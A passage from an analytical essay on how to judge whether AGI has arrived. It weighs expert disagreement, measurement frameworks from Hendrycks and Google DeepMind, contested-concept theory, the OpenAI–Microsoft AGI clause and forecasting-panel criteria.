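| AGI is far off | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| AGI is near | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| AGI has arrived | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

To get the fourth column, we multiply each state's prior by its chance of contention, which gives 0.03, 0.24 and 0.07. These add up to 0.34, the overall chance of contention. Dividing each by 0.34 gives the new probabilities, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. We calculate the last column the same way, using the chance of no contention.

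Contention makes "far off" much less likely, but it barely changes the odds between "near" and "arrived". "Near" was three times as likely as "arrived" before the dispute began, and is about three and a half times as likely afterwards. The chance that AGI already exists rises only from one in ten to about one in five. In the original formula, V is 0.43 here, because the cases where AGI is near make contention fairly common without AGI.

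The claim in the title has much stronger support. If we combine "near" and "arrived" into one state, its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.91. The corresponding V is below 0.07, which is small enough for tangerine's argument. On these numbers, the argument works as long as its conclusion is that AGI is either near or has arrived.

That result depends heavily on the figure of 0.05. Suppose that broken proxies, hype and ordinary confusion would produce contention half the time even if AGI were far off. After contention, the probabilities would then be 0.49 for "far off", 0.39 for "near" and 0.11 for "arrived". We started with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so we have learned very little. Two people who disagree only about this number can reach opposite conclusions about tangerine's argument, and neither can look it up, because there is no data on how often people would argue about AGI if it were far off.

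People may stop arguing about whether AGI has arrived because they all think it has or because they all think it hasn't. The table treats both as silence, which raises the probability of "far off" to 0.86 and lowers that of "arrived" to 0.05. These figures seem to count against the no-dispute test, but they don't isolate the effect of agreement that AGI has arrived. Suppose the probability that informed people would agree it had arrived is 0.25 if it had, 0.01 if it were near, and 0.001 if it were far off. Observing that agreement would raise the probability of "arrived" from 0.10 to 0.87. This is a further reason to ignore silence when applying the no-dispute test.

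### A house and a cloud

Two other comparisons have become popular among people who think the term "AGI" is becoming less useful. One comes from a commenter on *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026. The question "Which way is my house?" has a simple answer from across the city, but not from the yard or inside the house, because the house is no longer a single point in the distance. The commenter had felt "inside the house" since GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The comparison supports the three-state table in one respect, since the lack of a simple answer doesn't tell you whether you are in the yard or the house.

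The other comparison, about hikers, does have a later stage in which the difficulty goes away. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026. The hikers see a mountain rising through the clouds and talk about what it would be like to be inside one. Hours later they notice a faint haze and wonder whether this is it. The mist thickens until they can see only ten metres, then nine, then eight. Then it thins until it is gone, and they can all agree that they are above the clouds. They cannot say when they entered the cloud, but they were plainly inside it at some point, and the idea of a cloud was useful because it led them to rope themselves together.

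Ord's hiking analogy comes close to showing how tangerine and the supporters of the no-dispute test could both be right. At the first haze, the hikers have reason to think the cloud is near, and at the top they have reason to be sure they have been through it. But Ord compares AGI to the cloud and superintelligence to being above it, so the hikers fully agree only once they have gone past AGI to something more powerful. If AI develops that way, the no-dispute test will confirm AGI very late.

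Ord's view also shows that someone can take open dispute as a sign that AGI is near without expecting upheaval soon. He wrote that it was "already getting a bit misty" and that people could reasonably debate whether AI had reached the cloud, his image for AGI's unclear boundary, although he would set the bar higher himself. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is already doubling the rate of scientific progress. He gave it only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and his median date was 2038.

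### When dispute would rise and then fall

A simple model gives the same shape as Ord's cloud. Suppose that each person calls a system AGI once its ability passes their own cut-off, and that systems keep improving. At first systems are below everyone's cut-off. Later they pass the lowest cut-offs, then half of them, and finally all of them. If a share s of informed people say that AGI has arrived, the chance that two people picked at random disagree is 2s(1 − s). This chance is 0.095 when s is 5 per cent, rises to its maximum of 0.5 when s is 50 per cent, and falls back to 0.095 when s is 95 per cent.

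The amount of disagreement is the same when 5 per cent of people say AGI has arrived as when 95 per cent do, so an observer must also record which side is in the majority to distinguish the two cases. This makes better use of the dispute than the original argument, which considers only whether people disagree. A shrinking minority who say no would suggest that the disputed period is ending, provided that the people who change sides have examined the system.

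Psychologists find a similar pattern with everyday words. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* describes a list of activities in which tennis and swimming are clearly sports, and picnicking and talking clearly are not. Chess, darts, hunting and kite flying fall in between, and the researchers expected people to disagree about them. The usual explanation, according to *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, is that people put the cut-off in different places. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* recounts that individuals also change their own answers. The psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people whether various items belonged to categories such as fish and sports, and participants changed some of their answers when asked again a month later. Brief agreement about a borderline system might therefore not last, which is a reason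 for the no-dispute test to require a year of agreement.

These studies compare many items at one time, whereas the model is about one technology over many years. To apply their findings to the model, we have to assume that each new generation of AI is further along than the last by everybody's standard, like a steady move from picnicking towards tennis. Progress may not be like that. One commenter on *AGI is Here* thought that current models were still bad at continual learning, the ability to go on acquiring skills after training. He did not expect scaling to fix this, and said that a good solution might take six months or six years. Until then, someone whose definition requires continual learning would still say that AGI had not arrived. A system can therefore be close to AGI in ability and still be years away from it, unlike the friends in the holiday story, who can be close to New York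 in both distance and time.

Dispute is a sign that AGI is near only if the cut-offs for AGI also stay fixed. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted new criteria for planets, and the number of planets in the solar system fell from nine to eight, although Pluto itself had not changed. If people raise their standard for AGI each time a system approaches it, dispute can continue at the same level for as long as systems improve. Agreement might also come without much progress if people lower the standard.

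tangerine states two further assumptions in footnotes. One is that the people involved are rational. In the model, this means that they know what the systems can do, apply their own cut-offs correctly and say what they think. The other is that interpretations of "AGI" have a unimodal distribution, which means that they cluster around a single most common meaning, with fewer people holding each more distant one. If there are two clusters instead, the average interpretation may be one that nobody holds. Imagine that half of all informed people want a system to match an ordinary adult at a computer, and that the other half want it to outperform every expert, including at physical work. Once a system meets the lower standard, s rises to 50 per cent and stays there until another system meets the higher one. Dispute would remain at its maximum for the whole interval, perhaps for decades, and would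 reveal nothing about how much of the interval was left.

Even a single cluster of cut-offs for AGI would not make dispute fall if people's reasons for disagreeing had little to do with ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, which come mostly from politics, art and morality. Competent users of such a concept disagree endlessly about its proper use, because applying the word is partly a form of praise and they value different things. The paper finds several of these features in "intelligence". Its example is the argument in 2023 over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model did, but argued about whether it counted. This doesn't show that they would go on arguing about a much better system, since people with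 different cut-offs for ability would also disagree about a borderline one. But if Gallie's account does fit "AGI", the dispute may never end. It would then be a sign of rival values as much as of progress, and if it did end, that might only mean that one side's values had won.

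## The view that opinion should be set aside, because AGI can be measured or because the word is contested

The no-dispute test relies on people no longer arguing about AGI, while tangerine's argument relies on their having started. Other researchers would give no weight to either, because they think the dispute tells us little about machines. Some of them think AGI is measurable, so we should measure it rather than ask experts whether it has arrived. Others think people argue about AGI mainly because they want different things from technology, and that no measurement would end the dispute.

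### Scoring a machine with tests made for people

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, including Gary Marcus, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their test for this on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly, a method called factor analysis. Each group points to a broad ability, such as visual processing, which contains narrower ones, such as finding a path through a maze. The theory draws on more than a century of this work, and most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it.

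Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory and give each ten points out of a hundred. They divide each ability's points among narrower abilities, describe tasks for these, and add up the system's points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people know and want), one for planning and one for adaptation. One theory-of-mind question is about a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. For adaptation, the system sorts cards by a rule it has to infer from being told whether each choice was right. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, lost the point for adaptation and half the points for induction, so it got seven out of ten.

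| Ability (ten points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

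Both models scored zero on storing new memories, which covers tasks people do without effort, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or the name of someone they met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deficit a kind of amnesia and think it may be the biggest obstacle to AGI. In October 2025 they considered a score of 100 per cent unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project website still gave scores for only these two models, so it did not compare GPT-5 with newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

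A profile like this can resolve some arguments that look like disputes about AGI. If one person says that GPT-5 does better than most graduates in a mathematics exam and another says that it cannot remember what you told it last week, the table shows that both are right. Opinion also has no influence on GPT-5's score of 57 per cent.

### What the choice of abilities, weights and threshold decides

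Somebody had to choose those ten abilities, the equal weights and the pass mark. If the only justification for those choices is that experts accept them, then Hendrycks and colleagues still rely on agreement, but at an earlier stage.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one of many reasonable configurations. The choice makes a large difference to the total. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 74. If a system's score were that of its weakest ability, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst component, which is closer to scoring by the weakest ability than to their own method.

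However, the weights do not affect which systems pass. A system with full marks for every ability scores 100 per cent under any weighting, and a system that falls short on any ability that carries weight scores less. Two people who weight the abilities differently will disagree about how far GPT-5 was from AGI, but not about what it would have needed to get there. The total is therefore the least important part of the framework. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and be unable to store any memories, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

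The list of abilities matters more, because adding one changes what a system has to do. The authors have a better answer here, since they took the list from psychologists, who had worked it out from data about people, not to pass or fail any company's model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts this in the framework's favour, because nobody can drop an inconvenient ability after seeing a model's results without openly revising the standard. A company that picks its own benchmarks can easily drop an inconvenient one.

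But a list that works for people may leave out things that machines lack. Factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ. If all healthy adults had some ability equally, it would not show up in the correlations between their test scores, and nobody would think to test a machine for it. The same paper also points out that a test that works well on people may measure something else in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by specifying tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so a tester can rephrase a question or write a new one if a model seems to have memorised the answer.

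The threshold is the weakest of the three choices. According to the paper, a score of 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover. Most well-educated adults would presumably lose points somewhere, and some would lose many. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote several books, but she would have lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing. If people are the clear cases of general intelligence, a definition that excludes Keller is too strict. It makes more sense to treat full marks as a proxy test. A system that gets them is very likely to be AGI, but one that doesn't may be AGI too.

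Even so, agreeing on a method is different from agreeing on a verdict. People chose to set the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100 degrees, but they cannot change tomorrow's temperature by agreeing about it. Similarly, someone who accepts the tests now will have to accept their result for a system built in 2030, even if it is unwelcome. The grading still depends on opinion, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade the systems and others to decide whether they find a grader's judgment reasonable. But the graders answer much narrower questions than whether AGI has arrived, such as whether a model summarised a film's plot correctly, and people who have seen the film rarely disagree about that.

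Thermometers also had the advantage that mercury and alcohol gave nearly the same readings. The equivalent for AGI would be for two independent teams' tests to give the same results.

### A second framework that makes different choices

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose another way to measure progress. Their coauthors include Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel. Burnell and colleagues think earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines with people carefully enough.

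Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (which includes monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. This list only partly matches that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who give metacognition no area of its own and spread social skills over several abilities. Speed accounts for a tenth of the score used by Hendrycks and colleagues, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues also include control of a body under generation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills.

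Testers first give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages, with no total. Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would amount to AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

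They do say that a system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, most people have significant cognitive weaknesses too. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if the scores were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A machine could therefore be as able as a typical person and still fall short of this profile, which is a reason to set the threshold by looking at whole people rather than one faculty at a time.

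The same machine could also score differently under the two frameworks. Suppose a system forgets each conversation when it ends but keeps written notes and searches them before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. They object to replacing memory with search or very long inputs, because these workarounds are inefficient and fail when a task depends on weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools and accept any way of remembering that works. The system might therefore score high on memory under their framework and zero under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

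Burnell and colleagues recognize the difficulty. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, a history quiz measures its ability to search, not its memory, and they compare this to judging a person more intelligent because she has a calculator. They propose giving the people in the sample the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't settle whether the notes are part of the machine's mind. More testing would help if the real question is whether notes are good enough, because both teams could give the system a job that lasts a month and see whether the notes fail.

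The same approach could eventually justify the choice of abilities. If systems that do badly at metacognition also make serious mistakes at work, that is a reason to keep metacognition on the list, whatever experts think of it. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish empirically how the faculties relate to real-world performance. Many of the tests do not exist yet, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the paper shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework together with an online competition, set up by Google DeepMind, to build evaluations. Until the tests are ready, nobody can check whether the two frameworks agree as well as mercury and alcohol thermometers do.

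### Intelligence as a term of approval

Some critics think the two teams' choices were never purely technical. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a remark cruel, for example, describes its effect on the listener and also condemns it. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise describes it and expresses approval. Anyone who designs a test of intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having.

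Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such decisions in many definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, which leaves out most of what parents do for their children. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The Google DeepMind researchers who proposed levels of AI performance said at first that they only wanted a common vocabulary. But they then included tasks that people value for reasons other than money, even though these are harder to measure, and excluded physical tasks without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think people disagree about AGI because their values conflict. They see the disagreement as part of the subject and don't consider any of these decisions a mistake.

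A year later, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues applied this to the goals of AI research and named six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, which can make agreement on a verdict misleading and also affects goals. A company can say it is building AGI, a government can subsidise the work and a newspaper can report progress, although each has a different machine in mind. Another is presuming value-neutrality, which means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices. They cite attempts to define a "universal intelligence" as examples. They advise treating the disagreement as a sign of conflicting values, pursuing several specific goals, and no longer using AGI as the goal that guides the whole field.

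If they are right, the dispute about AGI may grow only because more people notice what the word could be used to justify, which would weaken tangerine's argument.

But values explain why people choose different definitions better than they explain what happens once a definition is chosen. "Healthy" is also a thick concept, and doctors have to make value judgements when they decide which conditions to treat as diseases, but whether a patient has a fever is still a matter of fact. Similarly, once Hendrycks and colleagues had decided to test for long-term memory, GPT-5's score of zero was a finding, even for people who think memory matters little. Not all disagreements about AGI come from values, either. The two teams might value memory equally and still disagree about the system that takes notes.

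### Whether "AGI" is essentially contested

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention privacy as a comparable case, because some scholars think that disagreement about what privacy means is useful and allows the idea to adapt as technology changes. Those scholars call it an essentially contested concept, Gallie's term for one whose users never stop disagreeing about how to apply it. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with a dispute about whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera. The people who disagree mean the same thing by "oils", so one of them is wrong about the paint. But a dispute about whether the picture is a work of art may continue even when everyone knows everything about the picture, because the parties disagree about what the term should apply to.

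Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind. The second column below applies them to "AGI".

| Gallie's condition | Does "AGI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with an achievement that people value | Partly. Companies present AGI as a triumph, but Gubrud described it as a military danger. |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes. Both teams needed ten abilities to describe it. |
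| People can reasonably describe it by ranking the parts differently | Yes. Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first. |
| Circumstances can change the concept in ways that nobody can predict | Yes. Common definitions dropped physical tasks when robots proved harder to build than expected. |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and defends its own use against theirs | Only for some users. |
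| All sides recognise an original example from which the concept derives | No machine has this role, though the human being might. |
| Competition between the rival uses helps to sustain or develop the achievement | Unclear. |

People under the illusion of consensus don't meet the fifth condition, because they think they agree and so cannot be knowingly defending their own use of the word against someone else's. Researchers who publish definitions of AGI meet it, but most newspaper readers probably don't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to dispel the illusion, and if they succeed, "AGI" will become more like Gallie's concepts.

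The sixth condition distinguishes a contested concept from an ambiguous word. Two people who argue about whether a painting is art are arguing about the same thing partly because they both recognise earlier works as art. If people who argue about AGI have no common example, they may only be using one label for several ideas. Their dispute would then end once they chose different labels, and Gallie did not expect disputes about art to end that way. The last condition is hard to assess. Competition between definitions has done some good, since Chollet's rival definition led to puzzles that exposed weaknesses in models that did very well on exams, but it has also wasted a lot of time.

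*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* does not decide whether AGI has an example that all sides recognise. It uses the partial fit only to predict that better evidence about what machines can do will not be enough to end the dispute. That prediction is reasonable for evidence that leaves people's standards unchanged, but it does not imply that the dispute will last forever or that we can learn nothing from it. "Democracy" is a standard example of an essentially contested concept. If people who used to live under an absolute monarch start arguing about whether their country has become a democracy, their different ideas of democracy explain why they disagree, but they probably started arguing because something changed, perhaps because the king allowed elections.

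### Judging the definitions instead of the machines

If the disagreement is about which definition to use, we can examine the definitions. The same paper, a preprint from June 2026, proposes a procedure for doing so. It comes from design science, a kind of research that builds a tool for a practical problem and then evaluates it. The user takes a definition of AGI and marks it low, partial or high on five questions:

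- Can competent people apply it and get the same result?
- Does it require breadth, in a form that nobody can narrow after seeing how a system has done?
- Does it make clear whether a system has to act on its own?
- Does it specify the people or standard to compare a system with?
- Does it keep the same meaning over time?

The user then writes down who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. The procedure gives no total score, because one number would hide the differences that the procedure is meant to expose.

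None of the definitions in the paper gets the highest mark on every question. Chollet's measure and the standard from Hendrycks and colleagues score best, with three high marks and two partial ones each. The common idea that AGI means doing better than people at most cognitive tasks scores worst, with four low marks and one partial. Anyone who uses it can choose the tasks and the people after seeing the results.

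The paper then applies the procedure to a typical claim from 2023 to 2025, that existing systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds under the loose definition if we accept the speaker's choice of tasks. It fails under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who also compare machines with a well-educated adult, because they require the ability to remember things from one day to the next, which those systems lacked. The claim sounds plausible partly because it uses their demanding standard of comparison but leaves out their demanding list of abilities. Under OpenAI's charter, the claim can't be judged without evidence that machines have replaced workers on a large scale. Google DeepMind had placed the leading models at "emerging", the first level of AGI on its scale.

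Chollet's measure also counted against the claim, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24 per cent of a private set of his puzzles. GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series. The paper limits its verdicts to the sources it used, so anyone using it in 2026 would have to apply its definitions again to newer results.

The procedure does not choose between the definitions. According to the paper, public institutions should make that choice openly and answer for it. The marks also depend on a prior decision that a definition's job is to support a public yes-or-no verdict. A regulator who wanted an early warning would accept more false alarms, and might prefer a definition with poor marks.

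There is also no evidence yet that different people would get the same results from the procedure. One person selected the definitions, scored them and wrote the claim they were used to judge. The paper acknowledges this, asks others to repeat the scoring, and discloses that its author would benefit professionally if institutions adopted the wider programme behind it. Until someone does repeat it, the scores are one careful reader's opinion, which makes them an awkward basis for deciding whether to rely on opinion.

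### Clear cases of a contested word

Supporters of the no-dispute test can accept most of this and reply that contested words still have clear cases. People have argued for centuries about what counts as a democracy, but no sensible person has concluded that an absolute monarchy does. If values affect only how people classify borderline systems, a powerful enough machine would still be AGI on every view.

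Philosophers who use Gallie's term often reject this. They take "essentially" to mean that the dispute extends to a concept's central cases as well as its borderline ones. For example, classical Athens was the original democracy, but women and slaves could not vote, and most people today would not call a country with the same rules democratic. Athens went from a central case to a doubtful one because people came to value universal suffrage, though the facts about Athens had not changed. A machine that everyone accepted as AGI could lose its status in the same way if people later decided that general intelligence required something it lacked.

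Still, if a machine met every acceptable definition of AGI, people could call it AGI without giving up any of their values. Conflicting values would prevent such a clear case only if a machine had to fail one definition to meet another. For example, one person might require an AGI to choose its own goals, while another might require it to always defer to people.

The best-known definitions of AGI do not conflict in this way. A single machine could do most paid work, learn as efficiently as a person, remember what happened last week and use a body. It could satisfy all of the definitions even if the values behind them are irreconcilable, as long as people did not add requirements faster than engineers could meet them. The exception is someone like Gopnik, who rejects the concept of general intelligence.

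Measurement is better than polling for checking whether a system meets all these standards. But we have to ask people what the standards are, because the standards depend on what people care about. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to count, and neither a test score nor Gallie's theory determines who that should be.

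## The view that appointed judges should decide

Appointing a panel settles whose answers count. Somebody names the judges, decides how many of them must agree, and sets a deadline. A judge who thinks AGI must be able to build Dyson spheres can still object, but the other judges can outvote him. Unlike members of the public, judges can also demand access to a system before they vote.

The share of judges who must agree makes a large difference. Suppose nine judges examine a system, each has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, and their mistakes are independent.

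| Votes needed for "yes" | Chance of "yes" if the system is AGI | Chance of "yes" if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.002% |

Real judges would read the same reports and make some of the same mistakes, so a real panel would probably do worse than this. Requiring more votes would still prevent more false positives but cause more false negatives, including late detection. Two companies that would lose billions through a mistaken "yes" might want seven votes or more, while a regulator who feared missing a dangerous system might accept five or fewer.

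### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known arrangement of this kind began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to sell its ultimate goal, so it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract is 36 pages long and defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter.

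In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had attained AGI under that definition, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. OpenAI did not say how many of the six had to agree. The nonprofit had a duty to its mission, not to investors, which was a reason to trust it with the decision. But three of the directors (Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) also ran the company, which would have gained from a "yes" because Microsoft would have had no rights to its most advanced technology. Days after the report, the board dismissed Altman. He returned within a week, and by the end of the month only one of the six directors still had a seat, which shows that a panel's independence depends on how its members are replaced.

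The companies had also agreed on a financial condition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a summary of a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site that had seen documents OpenAI gave its investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that this could take many years, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

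Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence. Apple has earned about $100 billion in a single year, mostly by selling phones, and a company that built AGI might never earn that much if competitors matched it within a month and prices collapsed. The threshold also required judgement, because it referred to what the systems were *able* to earn, which somebody would have had to estimate before the money arrived. But it made good sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI could not cut them off by declaring AGI before it had systems capable of earning enough to pay them in full.

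In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from the board. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the panel's answer:

- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
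- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI.

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want a "yes", and Microsoft had a financial reason to want a "no". *OpenAI has an AGI problem* observes that the decision was no longer OpenAI's alone and that Microsoft no longer stood to lose everything. Both changes made the arrangement fairer. But the announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them, what criterion they would apply or how many had to agree. Only OpenAI could start the process, so if it had built AGI and preferred not to say so, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

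The executives who relied on this clause thought little of the term "AGI". According to The Decoder, Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones that February. These remarks are consistent with the clause, since people who distrust a word have a good reason to want an outsider to decide when it applies in a contract.

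In a joint statement from February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. In April they amended the agreement again. Their announcements (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026) give identical terms and mention neither AGI nor the panel. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

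Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it, and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian report, adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. In July, Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported a further revision in which Microsoft gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models, though the April terms had already made its licence non-exclusive.

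The panel lasted six months and never had a declaration to verify. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, his opinion could no longer change what the company owed Microsoft.

There is only weak evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft tried expert judges and found them unworkable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. The clause was one of several things they traded. Still, Microsoft evidently preferred certainty to the chance of a favourable verdict, and fixed dates provided it without requiring anyone to decide what AGI is.

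### A majority of the forecasters' own panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, needs a rule for deciding when a forecast about AGI has come true, rather than for enforcing a contract. It regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The answer to its question depends on whether a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The panel must apply a demanding criterion, which requires an AGI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

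In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported a median forecast of an 80 per cent chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

People can easily forget the assumption when they repeat the dates. Someone who gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement by 2100, and a 50 per cent chance that it would come by 2050 if it came by 2100, would give only a 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050. For that person, agreement would become more likely than not some time after 2050. The remaining 20 per cent includes both the possibility that nobody builds AGI this century and the possibility that somebody does but most of the panel won't say so.

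This rule requires only a bare majority, so it is much easier to satisfy than the no-dispute test. If 51 per cent of the panel said yes and 49 per cent gave good reasons for saying no, the forecast would come true while informed people were still almost evenly divided. A bare majority is reasonable for scoring forecasts, because a few stubborn panellists could otherwise keep the question open until 2100, but it would be a poor reason for telling the 49 per cent that they were wrong.

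Panellists have little to gain from the verdict. One who had predicted 2035 would look more accurate if the panel voted that year that AGI had arrived, but a single vote rarely decides a large poll. Experts who work for AI companies have more at stake, since their employers profit from being thought close to AGI. The bigger problem is that many of the people who answered in 2026 will not be alive in 2090, so a forecast for the late part of the century is partly a guess about who their successors will be and what they will think "professional" means.

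### Written criteria and the people who apply them

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, writes its criteria down in much more detail. Its question about the first general AI system requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it,
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions,
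- score at least 75 per cent in every subject of a large academic exam and 90 per cent on average,
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

These four tasks are proxies for general intelligence. The question's author chose them in the hope that a system able to do all four could do most other things too. Their advantage is that forecasters know in advance what would count, and two people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can usually agree on whether a robot has built a model car.

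The rules still need judges. The site's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed, and the question can also resolve by a majority vote of its author and two AI experts he picks. It can even resolve on a confident and credible statement from a system's developers that the system meets the criteria. The developers have the most to gain, and somebody has to decide whether they are credible. The administrators have no stake in a particular answer, though forecasters would stop using the site if its decisions looked arbitrary.

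Discretion matters more as criteria age. A companion question about "weakly general" AI requires a system that could win the silver version of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that last took place in 2019. No system can enter it now, so the administrators have to judge whether one would have won. The question might never resolve if they read the rule literally, but forecasters may complain that they were predicting something else if they read it loosely. The most precise criteria often have this problem, because they refer to particular contests and data sets that people later abandon.

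### A judge who sets the work

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, proposed the Turing-AGI Test in January 2026 partly to avoid fixed tests, because companies can tune a system to a benchmark once they know its contents. In Ng's test, a judge invents the work, and neither the system nor its makers know in advance what it will be. The candidate gets a computer with a browser and video-call software, as a remote employee would, and has several days of training and feedback to reach a skilled person's standard.

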